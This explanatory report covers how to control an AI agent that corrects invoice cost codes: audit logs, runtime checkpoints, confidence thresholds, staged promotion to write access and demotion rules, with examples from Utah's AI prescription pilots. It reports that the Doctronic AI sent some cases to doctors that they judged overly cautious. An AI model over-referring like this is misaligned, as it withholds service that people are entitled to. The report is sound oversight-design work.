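Auditors already rely on automatic checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, says in its standard AS 2201 that fully automated checks generally don't break down because of human failure. An auditor who has tested such a check may rely on it in later years without repeating the tests, if the check hasn't changed and the company has effective controls over changes to its software.

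A fixed rule that blocks any code outside an approved list for each supplier could meet those conditions. A second language-model agent would be less likely to meet them, because its provider may update the model and small differences in wording can change its answer. It may also make the same mistakes as the first agent.

A second agent offers even less protection against fraud if one administrator controls both. The US Government Accountability Office's internal-control standards for federal agencies call for dividing key duties among different people. If an office has too few staff to do this, the standards allow other controls to address the same risk. For instance, a manager outside a small invoice team might check a sample of its corrections each week.

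MAS and a group of financial and technology firms have proposed a framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), for agents that act without waiting for a person to accept a recommendation. It places a checkpoint between each decision and its execution, so that no action runs until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The automatic check can deny, escalate, execute or observe an action, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) lists routine payments within preset limits among the proposed uses.

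Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and doesn't anticipate future ones. A bank therefore can't cite it as permission to remove an approver. MAS has nevertheless released sample software for SAFR. Tan's *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (2026) quotes MAS's managing director as saying that many questions remain.

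There is a good case for automatically approving routine corrections within limits that a named person has set, but a much weaker one for counting a second agent as the second person that a company's policy requires. If the invoice team wants software to approve corrections, it should change the policy openly and agree with its auditor beforehand on how to test the new control.

### Records an auditor can follow

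An auditor who picks the plumber's invoice a year later should be able to trace its cost code to the person or software that chose it. Recommendation queues and direct write access need somewhat different records to make this possible.

| Record | Recommendation queue | Direct write access |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | The agent's account and the reviewer's name | The agent's account and the person responsible for its permissions |
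| What changed | Old code, proposed code and final code | Old code and new code |
| Why | The agent's reason and the evidence on the reviewer's screen | The agent's reason, its evidence and the results of automatic checks |
| Authority | The reviewer's right to approve that kind of change | The limit that allowed the change and who approved that limit |
| Software | Versions of the model, instructions and rules | Versions of the model, instructions and rules |
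| When | Times of the proposal, decision and write | Times of the checks and write |
| What happened next | Approval, edit, rejection or expiry, and any later revert | Write or block, and any later revert |

The agent needs its own account. If it logs in as a clerk, the system will record its changes under the clerk's name even though she never saw them, and the auditor won't be able to test for separation of duties. Reviewers shouldn't share an account either.

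The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the log. SAFR proposes a log that the system can only add to and that would show any tampering. According to Fintech News Singapore, it would record the proposed action, the rules the system applied and the outcome. The log should also include blocked and rejected proposals, because an auditor who sees only completed changes can't tell whether a check ever stopped anything.

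MAS's guidelines add an inventory of AI systems, with details such as each system's approved uses and who is accountable for it. For the invoice agent, the inventory would link an account name in the log to a manager who can answer questions about it.

Under the AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. The Act sets no such period for a cost-code agent, and six months would be too short for an annual audit. The invoice team should keep the log of each correction for as long as it keeps the invoice. It should also keep the instructions and rules in force at the time, because an auditor can do little with a version number if the version itself can't be retrieved.

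## Deciding which corrections the agent may write

Law and company policy determine who decides some of the invoice team's corrections. For the rest, the team can combine the two designs by letting the agent write the corrections that are nearly certain to be right and queue the doubtful ones. The earlier calculations assumed that each of the 1,000 daily corrections had the same 95% chance of being right, but some are nearly certain and others are little better than guesses.

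### Dividing the workflow

The team can divide the work in four steps:

1. Group corrections by type. Corrections of one type should go wrong for similar reasons and do similar damage when they do. Bills from suppliers that have only ever used one cost code make a useful type. "All invoices" is too broad, because the easy corrections would hide the hard ones.
2. Send people the types that law, policy or an agreed control reserves for them.
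3. Send people the types that the company can't undo, such as a new code that would release a payment. If the software can keep the payment on hold, the correction can go on to the next step.
4. Apply confidence thresholds to the rest.

The order matters because a threshold only compares average costs. If policy requires approval above $5,000, a correction to a $9,000 invoice needs approval even when it is 99.9% likely to be right.

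Types can also be too narrow. If a type comes up only twice a month, collecting 50 examples to check takes more than two years, so leaving it in the queue is simpler.

### The two thresholds

In the earlier comparison of the two designs, review earned more than direct writing when (1 − p)·d·c > r + p·(1 − a)·b. Here p is the chance that one particular correction is right. Solving for p gives the confidence threshold above which the agent should write:

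p* = (d·c − r) / (d·c + (1 − a)·b) = $34.00 / $36.24 = 0.94

A second limit marks where review stops being worth its cost. Setting the value of a queued proposal to zero gives:

Lower limit = ((1 − d)·c + r) / (a·b + (1 − d)·c) = $26.00 / $31.76 = 0.82

The agent therefore writes corrections that are more than about 94% likely to be right, and people review those between 82% and 94%. Below 82%, the reviewers' time and the errors they miss outweigh the benefit of the right corrections.

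Suppose the day's 1,000 corrections, 50 of them wrong, fall into three groups:

| Confidence | Corrections | Share right | Value if written | Value if reviewed | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 99% | $5,124 | $3,810 | Write |
| Medium | 200 | 90% | $240 | $517 | Review |
| Low | 100 | 77% | A loss of $764 | A loss of $154 | Neither |

Choosing the best treatment for each group earns about $5,640 a day, compared with $4,600 for letting the agent write every correction. Nearly three-quarters of the gain comes from leaving the low group alone. Under this policy, reviewers see 200 proposals a day, less than half of what three people can handle.

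The limits move when the costs or the reviewers change:

| Case | Agent writes above | People review | Not worth reading below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.82 |
| A wrong correction costs $500 | 0.99 | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Reviewers catch 82% of errors | 0.95 | 0.69 to 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Reviewers catch 31% of errors | 0.88 | Nothing | 0.88 |
| A review costs $5 | 0.88 | Nothing | 0.88 |

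When mistakes cost $500, both limits rise, because a reviewer may miss an error even in a proposal they check. The 31% is the share of rule errors that reviewers caught in the emissions experiment. When reviewers catch so few errors, paying someone to read a correction never helps, so the team should either ignore it or let the agent write it.

### Checking the confidence figures

The thresholds work only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 96% of the corrections it rates at 96% are right. If only 90% are right, writing them earns $1.20 each, while reviewing them would earn $2.58.

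To test this, the team can recheck a random sample of corrections with similar confidence scores, just as it does to measure overall accuracy. If 360 of 400 corrections rated at 96% are right, the true rate is probably between 87% and 93%, so corrections with that score belong in the queue. The team can keep using the agent's scores if it treats "96%" as 90%.

The organization should test the agent's calibration separately for each type of correction, because an agent that is overconfident about new suppliers and too cautious about regular ones can look well calibrated on average.

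The scores have to be calibrated, and they also have to separate right corrections from wrong ones. An agent that rated every correction at 95% could be calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell which corrections were wrong.

### Equal accuracy, different amounts of review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much this separation matters. They work mainly at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, the agent had to determine whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence level, and any verdict with confidence below a threshold would go to a clinician.

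The researchers used half the cases to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. To pass, the agent and clinicians together had to be right at least 76% of the time, with 95% confidence. That is a low target by bookkeeping standards, but the best systems reached only about 76% alone.

| | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 72.8% | 72.5% |
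| Accuracy on the half it was most confident about | 79.2% | 83.7% |
| Cases sent to a clinician | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |

Sonnet 5 needed less review because its mistakes were more concentrated among its low-confidence verdicts, so a confidence threshold removed more errors for each case sent to a clinician. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, Sonnet 5 would have given the right one higher confidence about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance.

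The exact percentages are less reliable than the general finding. Each system used a limited number of confidence values, so its threshold could move only in steps, and both systems overshot the target. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 without review, and its confidence values distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. It still needed human review for 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold was far stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person.

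Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinician review would produce the right answer 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5 would still pass at 67.7%, but GPT-5.4 would need 80.5%. In the emissions experiment, the more accurate group of workers was right 68% of the time. With reviewers that accurate, Sonnet 5 would barely pass and GPT-5.4 would fail.

The study's method is useful to an invoice team even if its numbers aren't. A threshold will often do worse on new cases than on the ones used to choose it. Only 46% of the thresholds passed on the second half of the cases when the researchers aimed exactly at their targets, compared with 95% when they aimed five points higher.

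### Finding enough history to automate

A company can estimate which steps are predictable before it has an agent. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) did this with an event log, the record of each step that people and software took in a process. The log covered 251,734 purchasing and payment cases at a multinational company, with about 1.6 million events.

They sorted the events into situations, defined by the latest step, the type of item, the value, whether a person or software acted, and whether the company checked the invoice against a delivery. A step would go to a person in any of three circumstances:

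- The log held fewer than 50 examples of the situation.
- The average value in that situation was too high.
- What happened next varied too much.

They measured variation using entropy, which is zero bits if the same step always follows, one bit if two steps are equally likely, and two bits if four are.

Suppose the plumber has sent the invoice team 60 bills, all of which were assigned to building repairs. That history is long and has no variation, so its entropy is zero. A builder whose 60 bills are split evenly between repairs and new construction has an equally long history, but its entropy is one bit, so his bills go to a reviewer.

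The definition of a situation can change whether a case goes to a reviewer. The plumber's water cooler looks like a routine repair if the definition includes only the supplier, but if it also includes the kind of purchase, there are no earlier examples and the case goes to a reviewer. Finer definitions also leave fewer examples of each situation. In the purchasing log, adding context raised the number of situations from 42 to 668, and the share of events whose particular next step had fewer than 1,000 examples rose from 3% to 13%.

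Even when most steps in a process are automatic, most cases can still need a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, 53% of steps could run automatically, but only 7% of cases could run from start to finish without a person. With a limit of two bits, the figures were 72% and 50%. Similarly, if a correction changes three fields and each change is 94% likely to be right, with independent errors, all three are right only 83% of the time. The team should therefore apply its threshold to the whole correction.

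Pal and Bhattacharya then used the earliest 80% of cases to build a simple simulated agent that always chose the most common next step, and tested it on the rest. At the two-bit limit, the accuracy they predicted from the log (67.5%) was reasonably close to the accuracy they measured (63.7%). But that accuracy is far too low to let an agent write directly to the invoice records, so the team would need a much stricter limit.

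"Accurate" here also means matching the company's past choices. If clerks always put one supplier under the wrong code, the history would look ideal for automation. The team should count only codes that someone has checked, and leave out the agent's own corrections until a person has confirmed them.

### Promoting a type from the queue

History and confidence scores identify good candidates for direct writing. The agent can then earn write access to each type in stages:

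1. **Silent trial.** The agent prepares corrections that nobody sees, and the team compares them with codes that clerks choose independently. The clerks can't be influenced by suggestions they haven't seen.
2. **Reviewed proposals.** The corrections enter the queue. The team measures the catch rate and rechecks a random sample of decisions.
3. **Capped writes.** The agent writes a limited number a day, perhaps 50, and someone checks all of them soon afterwards. This stage can reveal faults in the writing itself, such as an unexpected effect on a report.
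4. **Audit samples.** The team raises the cap to fit the normal volume and checks a random sample of applied corrections.

A named person should approve each promotion, using a pass mark set before the results come in.

### How many clean checks are enough

The rule of three is a quick way to set that pass mark. If a type's true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5% when n is 3/e. After n clean checks, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

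In the example, the agent should write a correction if the chance that it is wrong is below about 6%. To establish that, the team needs 50 checks that find no errors. If a wrong correction costs $500, the limit is about 0.75% and the team needs 400 such checks. At $2 a check, testing each type of correction costs $100 for the first limit and $800 for the second.

Even a correction type with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 61% chance of passing 50 checks without an error. Instead of requiring a perfect score, the team can allow one error in 80 checks or two in about 105, which gives roughly the same assurance that the true error rate is below 6%.

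It has to choose the number in advance, though. If it starts a new set of 50 whenever it finds an error, a type with a 7% error rate has about a 24% chance of passing within ten attempts.

The corrections checked must be a random sample of all corrections of that type. Fifty corrections to one supplier's bills are weak evidence about corrections to other suppliers' bills, and 50 from a quiet week may miss the unusual bills that arrive at year end.

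### Moving a type back to review

The team should decide in advance what will cost a type its write access. Reasonable conditions include:

- Three errors in the latest 50 audit checks. A type with a 1% error rate has about a 1% chance of showing that many, while one with a 10% error rate has about an 89% chance.
- A single error of a kind the safeguards should have made impossible, such as a changed amount or bank account.
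- A sudden rise in corrections to one code, which may indicate a common-cause error.
- A new model, new instructions or a revised list of cost codes.
- Confidence scores that no longer match the results.
- Missed audits. If nobody has checked a sample for two weeks, the team no longer knows whether the type still qualifies.

Software can apply most of these conditions automatically. A mistaken demotion adds a few days of review, while waiting for a meeting could let hundreds of wrong corrections through.

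According to Chatrath and colleagues, changes to the agent or its work require new runs, while changes to cost assumptions or targets need only a new calculation from the existing records. If the invoice team decides that a wrong correction costs $90 instead of $60, it can work out the new threshold in minutes.

A model update could send every correction type back to review at once and give three reviewers 1,000 proposals a day. The team can avoid this by running the new version silently beside the old one and switching each type over after the new version passes.

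### Two examples from medicine

Medical laboratories have released some test results automatically for decades, a practice called autoverification. For instance, software releases a blood potassium result if the measuring machine reports no fault, the value is within set limits, and it hasn't changed implausibly since the patient's last test. Laboratory staff review any result that fails a check. The limits can differ by test, much as the invoice team's thresholds differ by type. The software relies on fixed rules rather than a model's assessment of its own answer, so staff can test each rule with made-up results. A doctor may still act on a wrong result before the laboratory corrects it, so being able to amend the record is only partial protection.

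Utah is testing a staged transfer of authority over prescription renewals to an AI system. Under the state's agreement with Doctronic, the AI checks the patient's identity and existing prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. A later Utah pilot lets an app from Nolla Health write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the stages for Doctronic, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes those for Nolla.

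| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every case before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

Accounts of Doctronic's stages differ. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine, which is a far stronger test than reviewing 250 patients in total. The programme covers about 190 drugs, so 250 patients would average little more than one case per drug, and even if every renewal were correct, they would show almost nothing about the error rate for a rarely used medicine.

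Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. According to TechTarget, the other 28% of cases went to a doctor. The doctors thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and the rest overly cautious. In 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 recommendations that the first doctor didn't accept and 87 unnecessary referrals.

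When the first doctor asked for more information instead of approving a renewal, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This method favors the AI, because getting a second opinion only on rejections can only raise the rate of agreement. A fairer check would also send some approvals to a second doctor. The doctors worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, though the state has begun an independent review.

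The choice between the 91% and 97% agreement figures could decide whether a system advances. Doctronic's safety plan lists agreement with doctors as a measure but sets no pass mark. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla's app must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a reason why the patient shouldn't have the drug. Doctronic's results would fail that agreement standard at 91% and pass it at 97%.

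A separate target for dangerous errors is a good idea, but 100 patients may be too few to test it. If only ten of them had a hard stop and the app caught all ten, it could still be missing up to a quarter of such cases. Nolla could add invented patients with known hard stops, as an invoice team can plant errors in its queue.

About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents, but no robust evidence yet of benefits. Doctors were still authorising every request, so the incident record is weak evidence of what would happen without them. They were still doing so in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

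In the second stage, a patient may take a wrongly renewed drug before a doctor reviews the case. The invoice team can mostly avoid this kind of risk because a clerk can usually restore a cost code before anyone relies on it. Pharmacists provide some protection because the agreement requires Doctronic to label AI renewals and lets pharmacists refer any of them to a doctor.

In April, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state kept it going but removed two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports. An invoice team can similarly respond to a problem by withdrawing the agent's write access for one type of correction while it continues with the others.
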